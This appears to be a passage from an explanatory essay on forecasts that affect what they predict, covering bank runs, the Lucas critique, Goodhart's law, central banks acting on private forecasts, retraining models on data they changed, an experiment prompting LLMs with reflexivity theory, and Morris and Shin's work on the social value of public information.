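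Competition between rating agencies doesn't reliably help. If loan contracts use the lower of two agencies' ratings, only the tough ratings survive, because an agency that turned tougher would raise the firm's interest bill, making its own rating right and its rival's wrong. If contracts use the higher rating, only the soft ratings survive. The firm's future could therefore depend on which rating its contracts use. Of 50 contracts in a sample that Manso cites, 22 used the higher rating, 20 the lower and 8 an average.

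### The case that only one outcome is possible

All this assumes that beliefs can settle on either outcome, which Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin doubt. In *Rethinking Multiple Equilibria in Macroeconomic Modeling* (2001), they complain that sunspot theories never explain why beliefs shift or why weak banks should suffer more runs than strong ones. They blame an assumption economists had made for convenience, that everyone knows the exact state of the bank, knows that everyone else knows it, and so on.

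In their bank-run model, a number r measures the bank's prospects. A patient depositor gets zero if she withdraws, and r minus the share of other patient depositors who withdraw if she waits. Whatever the others do, she should withdraw if r is below 0 and wait if r is above 1. If r is between 0 and 1 and everyone knows it exactly, either a run or no run is possible.

If each depositor instead has her own estimate of r, with a very small error, anyone whose estimate is below 0 withdraws. Someone whose estimate is just above 0 realises that about half of the others have lower estimates and will probably withdraw. She would lose about a half by waiting, so she withdraws too. That gives the person with a slightly higher estimate a reason to withdraw, and so on upwards. Similar reasoning spreads downwards from 1, where depositors are sure to wait, and the two chains of reasoning meet at 0.5. A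 bank with r = 0.4 therefore suffers a run, while a bank with r = 0.6 doesn't. The run is still self-fulfilling, because the first bank would have been fine if its depositors had stayed, but no sunspot was needed to set it off. *Speculative Attacks* (Heinemann and Illing, 2000) extended the result to a wider class of probability distributions and found that it holds even if people can react to sunspots.

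If this describes real depositors, an oracle has no choice of outcome to make. But the result needs private information to be precise compared with public information. Measure precision as one divided by the variance of the error, and call it α for public information and β for private. Morris and Shin guarantee a single outcome if

α²(α + β) / (β(α + 2β)) ≤ 2π.

Suppose depositors' own estimates of r have a typical error (standard deviation) of 0.1, so β is 100. If a public forecast of r has a typical error of 0.2, α is 25 and the left side is about 3.5, which is below 2π (about 6.3). If the public forecast is as accurate as the private estimates, α is also 100 and the left side is about 67. If that forecast then puts r near 0.5, both a run and no run are possible again. Depositors now rely on the same number, so each can guess what the others think, and they can coordinate on either outcome.

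Better private information can restore the guarantee, but it has to improve faster than the public forecast. Once private estimates are much more precise than the public forecast, each halving of the public forecast's error requires private errors to fall to about a quarter of their previous size to maintain the guarantee.

An earlier paper, *Unique Equilibrium in a Model of Self-Fulfilling Currency Attacks* (1998), applied the same reasoning to speculators deciding whether to sell a currency that a government has promised to support. Morris and Shin concluded that the amount of information matters less than how public it is. They recommended prominent announcements to calm markets, and thought the American rescue package for the Mexican peso worked more through its publicity than through its $40 billion. That advice makes most sense when the economy is clearly sound. In the range where the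 currency could either survive or collapse, shared knowledge is what makes both outcomes possible.

This makes the theory less reassuring about AI oracles, because it applies best when people form their own views from scattered evidence. If an accurate oracle gives everyone the same answer, and users know this, its answer is public information in Morris and Shin's sense. If users also stop doing their own research, the precision of private information (β) falls while the precision of public information (α) rises.

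### What accuracy leaves open

If the first group has 100 banks, 5 fail when the oracle publishes 5%, and 95 fail when it publishes 95%. Both forecasts are perfectly calibrated and have an average squared error of 0.0475, so the usual measure of accuracy ranks them equally. It does rule out 32%, where the error is 0.218, but it doesn't account for the 90 additional banks that fail when the oracle publishes 95% instead of 5%.

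As Rubi and Johannes warned, something other than accuracy then has to determine which forecast is published. If developers keep retraining the system on recent failure rates, the result depends on its first forecast, as in the table. A developer who told it to assume the worst when in doubt would get 95%, much like Moody's stress test. A rule that picked the consistent forecast with the fewest failures would get 5%, as Manso's fee does, but choosing that rule means deciding which outcome is best. That is easy for bank failures and much harder for an exchange rate or an election, where an outcome that is good for one side is bad for the other.

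The choice exists only if people trust the oracle. For Palacio-Vera's trackers, the main obstacle to a correct public forecast is the forecaster's credibility. Suppose depositors already expect a 95% risk and move only halfway to any published number. If the oracle publishes 5%, they expect 50%, and 72.5% of the banks fail. The only forecast that would come true is the 95% they already expect. If they had started out expecting 5%, only a forecast of 5% would come true. For a forecast of 5% to come true when depositors expect 95%, they would have to move at least five-sixths of the way to the oracle's number.

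## Why do forecasts lose their value once people act on them?

People usually trust a forecasting method because of its record, but that record comes from a time when fewer people relied on it. Once they act on its forecasts, they may stop behaving as they did in the old data. For example, a government might adopt a policy because a model predicts good results, and the public might then change the behaviour that the model describes. A regulator might also use forecasts to prevent the trouble they predict, and later forecasts might then no longer reveal trouble. Both can happen even if the forecaster is honest and skilled.

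### The Lucas critique

Suppose a country's output rises above its normal level only when inflation is higher than people expected:

output gain = 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation)

For many years people expect 2% inflation, while actual inflation moves around. Later, the government decides to run inflation at 6% every year.

| Period | Inflation | Expected inflation | Output gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
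| Old data | 2% | 2% | 0 |
| Old data | 4% | 2% | 1% |
| Old data | 6% | 2% | 2% |
| New policy | 6% | 6% | 0 |

An economist who had only the old data could fit them perfectly with the line "output gain = 0.5 × inflation − 1", and would predict that 6% inflation raises output by 2%. A government that followed this advice would get the extra output only until people came to expect 6%. Going back to 2% inflation would then lower output by 2% until people came to expect 2% again.

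When the American economist Robert Lucas published *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), governments were using large forecasting models to choose policies. These models implied that permanently higher inflation would permanently lower unemployment. Lucas argued that they could give no useful information about the effects of a new policy, because people's decisions depend on what they expect, and a new policy changes those expectations.

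Even the 0.5 in the equation can change. In Lucas's model, a firm sees the price of its own product rise but can't tell whether its product has become more valuable or all prices are going up, so it produces more in case it's the former. If the two causes have varied equally in the past, the firm attributes half of any unexpected price change to its own market. If erratic policy then triples the variance of general inflation, the firm attributes only a quarter to its own market, and the 0.5 falls to 0.25.

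The old relationships can also make a policy look weaker than it is. Lucas gives the example of a tax credit for firms that buy equipment. Economists had estimated its effect as if firms expected it to be permanent, but a firm that expects the credit to end next year has an extra reason to buy now. For a credit that is typically absent for five years and then available for one, Lucas calculated that the increase in the amount of equipment firms want when it is introduced would be about 4.5 times what the standard method implied, though he thought the true ratio was probably somewhat smaller.

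Lucas accepted that the models made good short-term forecasts, but he attributed this to how forecasters used them. Forecasters re-estimated the equations often and mostly ignored data from before 1947. If an equation's recent predictions had been too high, they lowered its new ones by the average error. These adjustments let a model follow changes in behaviour without explaining them, so a good short-term record was no evidence that the model could predict the effects of a new policy.

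This is a problem for conditional forecasts, which predict what will happen if someone takes a particular action. For example, the earlier forecast of a 5% risk if the regulator helps the troubled bank would have to be based on past rescues. If bankers came to expect rescues, they might lend more recklessly, and the risk after a rescue might then be much higher than 5%.

The British economist Charles Goodhart had made a related point about monetary policy in 1975. Goodhart's law holds that a statistical relationship tends to break down once policymakers use it for control. For example, central banks tried to control inflation through the money supply because the two had moved together in the past. In 1993 the Federal Reserve's chairman, Alan Greenspan, told Congress that the links between money, income and prices had "largely broken down" (quoted by Fuhrer). Changes in banking may also have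 contributed, so this is not a clean test of the law.

### How much does it matter?

The economist Christopher Sims replied in 1982 that governments rarely change policy in the way Lucas had in mind. Most decisions, such as a small rise in interest rates, belong to a pattern that the public already knows. The old data contains many similar decisions, so a model fitted to that data can predict the effects reasonably well. In the example above, a government that let inflation reach 3% for a year, as it had often done before, would probably not change what people expected.

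Many economists responded to Lucas by building "structural" models, which start from people's goals and constraints because those were supposed to stay the same when policy changed. Arturo Estrella and Jeffrey Fuhrer found that some of these models were less stable across changes in monetary policy than the older models they were meant to replace. A model based on people's goals is stable only if it describes those goals correctly. Jesper Lindé, however, found in 2001 that the effects Lucas described could be large and that standard statistical tests would often miss them in samples of ordinary size.

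The critique also applies to the method that Lucas and Thomas Sargent recommended. Grossman credits this point to Cooley, LeRoy and Raymon in *Counterfactuals, Forecasts, and Choice-Theoretic Modelling of Policy*. If people look ahead as carefully as the theory assumes, they already allow for the chance that policy will change, so an economist shouldn't model a new policy as something nobody had thought possible.

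More recently, Alisdair McKay and Christian Wolf (2023) showed that economists can sometimes predict the effects of a new policy without a full structural model. Their method assumes that people care about a central bank's policy only because it affects current and future interest rates. Economists estimate how the economy responded to past surprises about those rates, then combine the estimates to match the rates that the new policy would produce. The match is approximate because economists have observed only a few kinds of surprise. The method also wouldn't work for the firms in Lucas's model, because their response depends on how erratic inflation has been as well as on the path of interest rates.

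### A central bank that follows a forecaster

A forecast can also lose its value because a decision-maker uses it well. Woodford (1994), in *Nonstandard Indicators for Monetary Policy*, shows this with a very simple economy. If we measure inflation as its distance from the central bank's target,

inflation = pressure + policy + noise.

Suppose the bank can observe the pressure. When it sees 3 points of upward pressure, it tightens policy by 3 points, and only the noise is left in inflation. Because the bank offsets the pressure, an economist who studies the data later will find that pressure doesn't predict inflation at all, and might advise the bank to stop watching it. If the bank took this advice, inflation would return.

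It is hard to know how often this happens. *Inflation Indicators and Inflation Policy* finds that the relationship between inflation and its possible indicators breaks down rather often. Forecasting models also did worse in the calm decades after the mid-1980s than in the volatile years before. Better policy could explain this, but *Indeterminacy and Forecastability* (Fujiwara and Hirose, 2011) offers another explanation, based on a model in which an economy is both more volatile and easier to forecast when expectations could settle in several ways.

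Now suppose the bank can't observe the pressure, but a private forecaster can. She publishes a forecast of inflation, and the bank tightens by λ points for each point she forecasts. She knows this and allows for it. If the pressure is 3 points and she forecasts f, inflation will be 3 − λf on average. Her forecast comes true if f = 3 − λf, which means f = 3/(1 + λ).

| Bank's response (λ) | Correct forecast | Bank tightens by | Inflation left over |
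| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 9 | 0.3 | 2.7 | 0.3 |
| 99 | 0.03 | 2.97 | 0.03 |

For any fixed response by the bank, there is a correct forecast, as Grunberg and Modigliani would expect. But the bank always has a reason to change its response. If λ is 1 and she forecasts 1.5, the bank can work out that the pressure must be 3, so it would do better to tighten by 2 points for each point she forecasts. The correct forecast then becomes 1, and the bank should tighten by 3 points for each point. The bank always wants λ to be one higher than it is, so its response and her forecast never settle.

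If the bank removed all the inflation the forecaster could foresee, her correct forecast would always be zero, and the bank would learn nothing from it. The bank can get close to its target by responding very strongly to the forecast, but if λ were 99, a forecast error of 0.1 points would move inflation by 9.9 points. Woodford notes that this gives the forecaster extreme power over the economy, and the arrangement works only because she would have no reason to use that power.

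A conditional forecast would solve the problem in this model. If the forecaster published what inflation would be with no change in policy, she would say 3, the bank would tighten by 3, and inflation would be on target. But nobody could check her forecast against what happened, because the bank would have prevented the inflation she forecast. Central banks often publish conditional forecasts that assume a particular path for interest rates.

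Bernanke and Woodford reached similar results in *Inflation Forecasts and Monetary Policy* (1997), using a more realistic model in which prices adjust slowly and both supply and demand can change unexpectedly. They were responding to proposals that a central bank should keep private inflation forecasts exactly on target. They found that under such a policy there is usually no consistent set of expectations, and that looser rules based on private forecasts often allow several. They concluded that private forecasts may contain useful information but that a central bank needs its own model of the economy.

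Woolsey (2011) objects in *Bernanke and Woodford on Targeting the Forecast* that the two economists assume every forecaster knows the one true model. If that were so, the central bank could hire one of them. But forecasters disagree and nobody has all the information, so Woolsey wants the bank to combine their forecasts with its own. Disagreement alone doesn't remove the problem, because if the bank fully offset whatever the combined forecasts revealed, every forecaster who understood this would predict on-target inflation. Woolsey's objection is stronger if forecasters misjudge how the bank will respond, as real ones presumably do.

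### Regulators who watch share prices

A bank's share price is a kind of forecast too, since it reflects what investors think the bank will be worth. Bond and Goldstein (2015), in *Government Intervention and Information Aggregation by Prices*, cite an official report on the US government's decision to rescue Citigroup in November 2008. According to the report, Citigroup's share price had fallen from about $14 to under $4 in less than three weeks. But investors were also trying to guess what the government would do, so the price was partly a forecast of the rescue.

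This makes prices hard to interpret. *Market-Based Corrective Actions* (Bond, Goldstein and Prescott, 2009) analyses the problem for regulators, company boards and activist shareholders. Suppose investors know exactly what a bank's shares would be worth without help, but the regulator doesn't. The regulator wants to help if the shares would otherwise be worth less than $50, and its help adds $20 to their value.

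| Value without help | What the regulator wants to do | Share price if it does so |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $20 | help | $40 |
| $40 | help | $60 |
| $60 | nothing | $60 |
| $80 | nothing | $80 |

A price of $60 could mean a weak bank that investors expect the regulator to help, or a sounder one that they expect it to leave alone. Every price between $50 and $70 is ambiguous in this way. If the regulator helped every bank priced at $60, the sounder bank would be worth $80, not $60. If it helped none, the weak bank would be worth only $40. If it helped at random, the sounder bank would still be worth $20 more than the weak one, so the two couldn't share a price. If they had different prices, the regulator could tell them apart and would help only the weak one, which would bring both prices back to $60. Bond and colleagues suggest that in a real market, dealers would refuse to trade over some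 range of values.

The regulator can avoid this problem if it has information of its own. If its own estimate of the bank's value is never wrong by more than $10, it can tell a $40 bank from a $60 one and act correctly. The regulator therefore needs its own information to make use of the market's, even though investors in this model already know everything. If its errors are only just small enough, Bond and colleagues find that a regulator who watches share prices may also intervene too often.

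They also suggest other remedies, including a prediction market on whether the regulator will step in. If the share price were $60 and traders were nearly certain of a rescue, the regulator would know the bank was weak. The problem also doesn't arise if the regulator's action lowers the share price, for example when it closes a weak bank and sells its assets cheaply to repay depositors. Weak banks' shares then fall even further below those of sound banks.

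Bond and Goldstein study investors who each know only a little. The share price reflects what they know only if they trade on it, and they trade less when the risk is higher. A regulator who helps weak banks using its own information protects investors from some losses, which makes them more willing to trade. If the regulator relies more on the price, investors lose some of this protection and trade less, which makes the price less informative.

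The regulator might therefore do better by committing to rely on prices less than it will later want to. In an earlier version of the work, *Government intervention and information aggregation by prices* (2011), Bond and Goldstein suggest it could do this by appointing an official who overrates his own information. The advice reverses if the regulator closes weak banks instead of helping them. The regulator's own information then adds to investors' risk, so committing to follow market prices can make those prices more informative.

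Government action can also change what investors study. In a model of China's financial markets, Brunnermeier and co-authors find that when the government trades to keep prices steady, investors may study the government's plans instead of companies.

An AI oracle's forecast can be ambiguous in the same way as a share price. If it gives a bank a 5% risk of failure, the bank may be sound, or the forecast may factor in a likely rescue. Users can ask the oracle whether it factored in a rescue, which they can't do with a price, but they would still need some information of their own to check the answer.

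### Retraining on data that the model has changed

An AI system trained on data from before people used its predictions learns how people behaved without those predictions. Suppose such a system replaces the private forecaster in Woodford's economy. In its training data the central bank ignored forecasts, so 3 points of pressure led to 3 points of inflation, and the system forecasts 3. If the bank now tightens by one point for each point forecast, inflation will be on target. The forecast will look badly wrong, even though the bank kept inflation down by acting on it.

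The developers might then retrain it on the latest data. In those data, pressure doesn't predict inflation, so the second version forecasts zero. The bank does nothing, inflation rises to 3 again, and the third version goes back to forecasting 3. The long-run outcome depends on how strongly the bank responds.

| Version | Bank responds by half | Bank responds one for one | Bank responds by double |
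| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0 | −3 |
| 3 | 2.25 | 3 | 9 |
| 4 | 1.875 | 0 | −15 |
| Long run | 2 | never settles | never settles |

Perdomo and colleagues' result from 2020, mentioned earlier, gives a general condition for retraining to settle. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner state it with three quantities:

- ε is the most that the data can shift when the model changes by one unit. The shift is the average distance that data points would have to move to turn the old data into the new.
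- γ is the least curvature of the loss, the formula that scores the model's errors. A high γ means that the loss rises steeply on either side of the best model.
- β is the most that the slope of the loss can change when a data point moves by one unit.

Retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β.

To see why, suppose the current model is a distance d from the stable one. Its data differ from the stable model's data by at most εd, which changes the slope of the loss by at most βεd. Because the loss has a curvature of at least γ, its lowest point moves by at most βεd/γ, so the next model is at most that far from the stable one. Each round therefore multiplies the distance by at most εβ/γ, which is less than 1 if the condition holds. When the model is a single published number and the loss is the squared error, γ and β are equal, so the condition is that the outcome moves by less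 than the forecast does. When the bank responds by half, the distance from the stable forecast of 2 halves each round.

Developers could also keep some of the old data. If the bank responds one for one, a second version trained on equal amounts of the original data and the first round of new data would forecast 1.5, and that forecast would come true.

The theorem assumes that the same model always produces the same data. This may not hold if people change how they use a system as they get to know it, in which case the Lucas critique applies to the response function too. For example, a central bank might at first adjust its response by half the change in the forecast, then by twice the change after a few years of good results. Forecasts that had been settling down with each retraining would then swing more and more widely.

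Frequent retraining resembles the adjustments that forecasters made in the 1970s. It can keep a system accurate while behaviour changes slowly, but the resulting record is weak evidence of what would happen if ten times as many people used the system. Sims's reply is also weaker here, because old data contain many small changes in interest rates but no case in which much of the public started consulting the same AI oracle.

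### Telling a model about feedback

Developers could instead try explaining feedback to the system. *Reflexivity as Prompt* (Park, 2026) tested whether this improves forecasts of the American stock market. The explanation was based on the investor George Soros's theory of reflexivity, which holds that share prices affect the business conditions they are supposed to reflect. For example, a company whose share price rises can raise money more cheaply. This may increase its earnings, which then seem to justify the higher price.

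Park asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro to predict whether the S&P 500 would rise or fall in the next month. The tests covered 144 months, half from the dot-com boom and bust (1996–2001) and half from the years around the global financial crisis (2004–2009). Each model saw either the previous 36 or 60 months of data. Park removed the dates and rescaled the prices so that the models couldn't look up what happened, though a model might still recognise the shape of a famous crash.

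All four versions of the prompt described seven stages of a boom and bust. The first gave only prices, the second added company earnings, the third explained reflexivity, and the fourth also explained how reflexivity works at each stage. The table shows the percentage of months in which each model predicted the right direction.

| Model and months of data | Prices only | Plus earnings | Plus reflexivity | Plus detail on each stage |
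| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5, 60 | 52.8 | 52.8 | 56.2 | 59.0 |
| GPT-5, 36 | 54.9 | 54.2 | 53.5 | 50.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, 60 | 56.2 | 52.8 | 52.8 | 52.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, 36 | 56.2 | 56.2 | 54.2 | 56.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, 60 | 54.9 | 57.6 | 56.9 | 59.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, 36 | 54.9 | 55.6 | 56.9 | 56.9 |

The second and fourth prompts both include earnings, so the difference between their results shows the effect of the full theory. With the full theory, GPT-5 got nine more months right when given 60 months of data but five fewer when given 36. Gemini gained two months in each case, and Claude gained one month or none. Park thinks GPT-5 needed the longer history to detect a boom building up, and treats the differences between models as a separate finding. Those differences could easily be chance, since a percentage based on 144 months has a standard error of about 4 points.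 Park gives no significance tests but acknowledges that two episodes provide limited statistical power.

Park also calculated the Sharpe ratio, which compares average returns with how much they vary, for an investor who held shares when a model predicted a rise and cash when it predicted a fall. Holding shares throughout gave a ratio of 0.35. Only 5 of the 24 combinations of model, prompt and data length did better, and the prompt in one of those left out the theory. The best, at 0.44, was GPT-5 with the full theory and 60 months of data. Explaining reflexivity sometimes made a model pessimistic too early. During the dot-com years, Claude's ratio with 36 months of data fell from 0.45 to 0.13 when Park added the explanation.

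The experiment tests whether models can use a theory about how other people's beliefs move markets, but not whether they can allow for their own influence. Share prices between 1996 and 2009 couldn't react to forecasts made in 2026. Park leaves the question of the models' own influence to future work. In Woodford's economy, a system that predicted the bank would respond, but not how strongly, still couldn't determine whether to forecast 2 points of inflation or 1.

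## Can an accurate public forecast make decisions worse?

A public forecast can make decisions worse even if it has no effect on what it predicts. This can happen when people want to match each other as well as be right. A share trader, for example, wants to know what a company is worth, but she also makes money by guessing what other traders will pay. The economist John Maynard Keynes compared this to a newspaper beauty contest in which readers win by picking the faces that most other readers pick.

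### Being right and matching others

*Social Value of Public Information* (Morris and Shin, 2002) turns Keynes's comparison into a model. Each trader chooses a value for a share. She loses points for the squared distance between her choice and the true value, weighted by 1 − r, and for the squared distance between her choice and the other traders' choices, weighted by r. Guessing the other traders' choices is zero-sum, because a trader who does it better gains at the others' expense. The traders as a group therefore do best when everyone is as close as possible to the true value.

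Each trader sees a published forecast y and also has her own estimate x. The forecast has precision α and her estimate has precision β, where precision is again one divided by the variance of the error. All the errors are independent. Her best choice is

(1 − r) × (her estimate of the true value) + r × (her estimate of the average choice).

Going by accuracy alone, she would put the true value at (αy + βx)/(α + β). To estimate the average choice, she has to consider how the others use their information. Suppose everyone gives weight k to their own estimate and 1 − k to the forecast. In a large market the errors in traders' own estimates cancel out, so she expects the average choice to be k times the true value plus (1 − k)y. Putting both estimates into her best choice gives x a weight of (1 − r + rk)β/(α + β). Everyone else is in the same position, so this must equal k. Solving for k leaves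 the forecast with a weight of

α / (α + β(1 − r)).

If r is 0, this is the weight that the forecast's accuracy warrants. It rises towards 100% as r approaches 1.

Suppose r = 0.75, β = 10 and α = 1. The forecast's typical error is $1, and that of a trader's own estimate is about 32 cents. If her own estimate is $10 and the forecast is $11.10, she should put the true value at $10.10. But the other traders have seen the forecast too, so she expects their updated estimates to average about $10.19. They are making the same calculation about each other, which pulls everyone further towards the forecast, and she ends up choosing $10.31. She has given the forecast a weight of 29%, when its accuracy warrants only 9%.

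The average squared error of the traders' choices is

(α + β(1 − r)²) / (α + β(1 − r))².

| Precision of the forecast (α) | Weight traders give it | Weight its accuracy warrants | Average squared error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| no forecast | – | – | 0.100 |
| 1 | 29% | 9% | 0.133 |
| 3 | 55% | 23% | 0.120 |
| 5 | 67% | 33% | 0.100 |
| 10 | 80% | 50% | 0.068 |
| 100 | 98% | 91% | 0.010 |

With α = 1, the traders would be better off with no forecast. The forecast does contain useful information, and if they all gave it a weight of 9%, their error would fall to 0.091. But a trader who did this alone would do worse, because the others would still be following the forecast.

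### How inaccurate does the forecast have to be?

Differentiating the error with respect to α shows that a slightly more precise forecast makes choices worse if

α < β(2r − 1)(1 − r).

This can happen only if r is more than a half, meaning people care more about matching others than about being right. For the traders above, the limit is 1.25. Above that, extra precision helps, but publishing is better than silence only once α exceeds β(2r − 1), which is 5 here. A forecaster should therefore publish nothing if the best precision she can reach is 3, but should publish her best forecast if she can reach 6. Morris and Shin give the example of Australia, which switched from monthly to quarterly trade figures because the noise in the monthly ones seemed to be making markets too volatile.

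Svensson (2006), in a comment also called *Social Value of Public Information*, accepted the algebra but argued that it supports publishing. The expression (2r − 1)(1 − r) has a maximum of 1/8, at r = 0.75, so more precision can do harm only if the forecast is less than one eighth as precise as each person's own information. Publishing is also better than not publishing whenever the forecast is at least as precise as that information, whatever the value of r. Svensson thought central banks would easily meet this standard, since they spend far more on analysis than any one trader, and cited evidence that the Federal Reserve forecasts better than private forecasters.

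In a reply also called *Social Value of Public Information*, Morris, Shin and Tong accepted both points but noted that the second standard can still be demanding. If r is 0.95, for example, the forecast has to be at least 90% as precise as people's own information.

Their more important objection was that a forecaster's errors may not be independent of everyone else's. A forecaster who relies on a mistaken conventional wisdom makes the same mistake as everyone else who believes it. In their example, two people's estimates have part of their error in common. The forecaster has two sources, one with twice as much of this shared error as the people's estimates and one with none. A forecast that combines both sources has an error variance of 0.5, while one that uses only the second has a variance of 1. But if r is 0.5, the average squared error of the two people's choices is 0.39 with the combined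 forecast and 0.35 with the less precise one. Both are better than no forecast, which would leave an error of 0.5.

Svensson replied that the first source would normally contain no more of the shared error than people's own estimates do, for example when a central bank collects and averages those estimates. Publishing the combined forecast would then cut the error to 0.2.

### When the forecaster is more accurate than any reader

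By Svensson's threshold, an AI oracle that is more accurate than its users would not make decisions worse in the original model. But it has to be more accurate on the specific question being asked. An oracle could forecast most companies' profits better than most people and still know less about one company than a supplier who has just lost that company's orders. It might also share its users' mistakes if it learned from the articles they read. Morris and colleagues worried that a central bank that shapes the market's beliefs will look to the market for guidance and see "merely its own reflection". An oracle that learned from what its users wrote after consulting it would have the same problem.

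An oracle much more accurate than any trader can still make the average choice worse. Suppose there are 100 traders like those above, and an oracle ten times as precise as any of them (α = 100). If it publishes its forecast, each trader's squared error falls from 0.100 to about 0.010. But the squared error of their average choice rises from 0.001 to about 0.0095, because the traders' independent errors mostly cancel without the forecast, while with it they all make nearly the same error. Most of this rise would happen even if the traders had no wish to match each other (r = 0), since the error would still reach about 0.0083.

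Morris and Shin discuss this effect but call their example simplistic, because people's errors are rarely independent. If a tenth of each trader's squared error came from mistakes that all the traders shared, the average without the forecast would have an error of about 0.011, and publishing the forecast would no longer make the average worse. An oracle is therefore most likely to make the average less accurate when it replaces many different sources of information.

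Whether publishing helps also depends on how much the average matters. Baeriswyl and Cornand (2011), in *Reducing overreaction to central banks' disclosures*, let λ be the importance of the average's error relative to differences between people's choices. Publishing then beats silence if

α/β > λ − 2(1 − r).

Morris and Shin's model has λ = 1. If λ is 2 and r is 0.75, the forecast has to be more than 1.5 times as precise as each person's own information. The condition is easier to meet when society benefits from people matching each other, as it might when firms choose a technical standard. *Efficient Use of Information and Social Value of Information* (Angeletos and Pavan, 2007) generalises the analysis to a wide class of such situations. In its framework, the result depends on whether people want to match each other more than is good for the group.

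An accurate forecast can also do harm when people decide one after another and learn from earlier choices. Imagine a queue of people choosing between two investments. Each has private evidence that is right 70% of the time and can see what the people in front chose. Suppose that when the earlier choices and a person's own evidence balance out, she follows her own evidence. The first few choices then reveal what those people knew. Once one option has been chosen two more times than the other, everyone else copies it, and they are right about 84% of the time. Now suppose a public forecast is right 75% of the time. The first person follows it even if her own evidence disagrees, because the forecast is more reliable, and so does everyone after her. Their choices no longer reveal their private evidence, so they are right only 75% of the time. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (2021) describes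 this effect and notes that a sufficiently accurate forecast would still help. In this example, it would have to be right more than 84% of the time.

### Free forecasts and private research

People also have less reason to gather information when they can get a forecast for free. Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz made a related point about markets in 1980. If prices already revealed all information, nobody would pay for research, and there would then be no information for prices to reveal.

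Kool, Middeldorp and Rosenkranz (2007) studied this question in *Listening Without Understanding*, using a market where traders bet on a central bank's future interest rate. They used an earlier model by Diamond, in which nobody gains by matching anyone else. Each trader gets the bank's forecast free and can pay for her own research. She can also infer some of what other traders' research has found from the market price, but random changes in supply keep her from inferring all of it.

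The table shows one case, in which a trader's own research has a precision of 10 and what everyone knows at the start has a precision of 1. Risk tolerance is 1, supply variance is 20, and research costs 0.347.

| Precision of the free forecast | Traders who pay for research | Average squared error of the price |
| --- | --- | --- |
| no forecast | 100% | 0.18 |
| 4 | 100% | 0.13 |
| 8 | 45% | 0.19 |
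| 9 | none | 0.30 |
| 12 | none | 0.20 |
| 20 | none | 0.09 |

Up to a precision of 4, the forecast adds to what traders know. Above that, some traders stop paying for research. Each extra unit of precision in the forecast then removes one unit from what traders can learn from the price, so they know no more overall. With a precision of 12, the forecast is better than any trader's research, but the price is still less accurate than it would be with no forecast. Svensson's defence therefore doesn't cover this problem. A later version of the work, *Central Bank Transparency and the Crowding Out of Private Information* (2011), makes the same point about forecasts that are more precise than private information.

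Diamond had drawn the opposite lesson from the model. He thought a company should publish enough to end private research, so that many traders don't each pay to find out the same thing. That is right if only the traders matter. Kool and colleagues object that consumers and businesses also base decisions on interest rates, so errors in the market cost far more than the research would. The same disagreement would arise over an AI oracle if its users stopped doing research that other people relied on.

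Whether a more precise public forecast leaves people worse off also depends on whether the effort they save on research counts as a benefit. *Optimal and Robust Disclosure of Public Information* (2022) extends Morris and Shin's model by letting people choose how much to learn. Under one of its assumptions about how much effort research takes, a more precise forecast can make decisions worse once r exceeds 0.25, but it can leave people worse off overall, with the saved effort included, only once r exceeds 0.75. The higher threshold depends on the kind of research people can do. *Impacts of Public Information on Flexible Information Acquisition* (2022) lets people choose more freely what to learn, and finds that they can be worse off overall even when r is below 0.5.

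The evidence is mixed. Middeldorp and Rosenkranz (2008), in *Central bank communication and crowding out of private information*, built a laboratory market closely modelled on the theory, and participants bought less information when they had a public forecast. But Middeldorp (2011), in *Central Bank Transparency, the Accuracy of Professional Forecasts, and Interest Rate Volatility*, compared 24 economies and found that where central banks were more open, forecasts of interest rates three months ahead were more accurate and rates were less volatile. This is evidence against serious harm from the openness central banks had tried by then. It is weaker evidence about other forecasts, because a central bank sets the rate that people are trying to predict, and forecasters can do well by repeating its hints.

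### Informing only part of the audience

If the trouble comes from everyone knowing that everyone else has seen the forecast, a forecaster could show it to fewer people. Cornand and Heinemann (2006), in *Optimal Degree of Public Information Dissemination*, worked out what share of people should see it in Morris and Shin's model. The best share is

(α + β) / (3rβ),

or everyone if this is more than 1. For the first group of traders, with α = 1, it is 49%. Traders who see the forecast know that about half of the others haven't, so they give it a weight of 14% instead of 29%. The average squared error over all the traders is 0.097, compared with 0.133 if everyone sees the forecast and 0.100 if nobody does.

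Cornand and Heinemann conclude that a forecaster should make the forecast as precise as possible and limit its audience if necessary. Limiting the audience helps much less when the forecast is accurate. If the forecast is as precise as each trader's own estimate, it is best to show it to 89% of traders, but this lowers the error only from 0.068 to 0.067. If it is at least twice as precise, everyone should see it. In this model, there is therefore no reason to limit the audience of an oracle that is much more accurate than its users, though there might be if the average choice were what mattered.

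All these results assume that people reason about each other without limit. In *Measuring Agents' Reaction to Private and Public Information* (2010), Cornand and Heinemann tested this assumption with 288 people playing in pairs. Each player tried to be close both to an unknown number and to the other player's choice. Both saw a common hint, and each also saw an equally accurate private hint. They gave the common hint more weight than its accuracy warranted, but less than the theory predicts. They behaved more like players using *level-2 reasoning*, in which a player assumes the other weights the hints only by their accuracy, and responds as well as possible to that.

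Cornand and Heinemann show that if people reason this way, a more precise public forecast always helps in Morris and Shin's model. The first group of traders would give the forecast a weight of 15% and have an error of 0.095, slightly lower than with no forecast. The harm Morris and Shin describe therefore seems less likely with real people than with perfectly rational ones.

Baeriswyl and Cornand tested the smaller audience with 126 people in groups of seven, setting r at 0.85. When the common and private hints were equally accurate and all seven players saw the common one, they gave it an average weight of 68%, compared with 87% in theory. When only five saw it, the average over the whole group fell to 48%, compared with 50% in theory. But that average includes the two players who hadn't seen the hint and so gave it no weight. The average among the other five works out at about 67%, almost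 the same as when everyone saw the hint, whereas the theory predicts a fall from 87% to 70%. Restricting the audience reduced the hint's average weight almost entirely by leaving people out.

Leaving people out is also unfair. In that experiment, a perfectly rational player could expect to earn about 330 points per round if she saw the common hint and to lose about 29 if she didn't. Baeriswyl and Cornand add that news now spreads so quickly that a central bank would struggle to limit a forecast to a chosen group. Cornand and Heinemann think leaks are less of a threat, because recipients would lose their advantage by telling everyone, and other people might suspect them of distorting the forecast.

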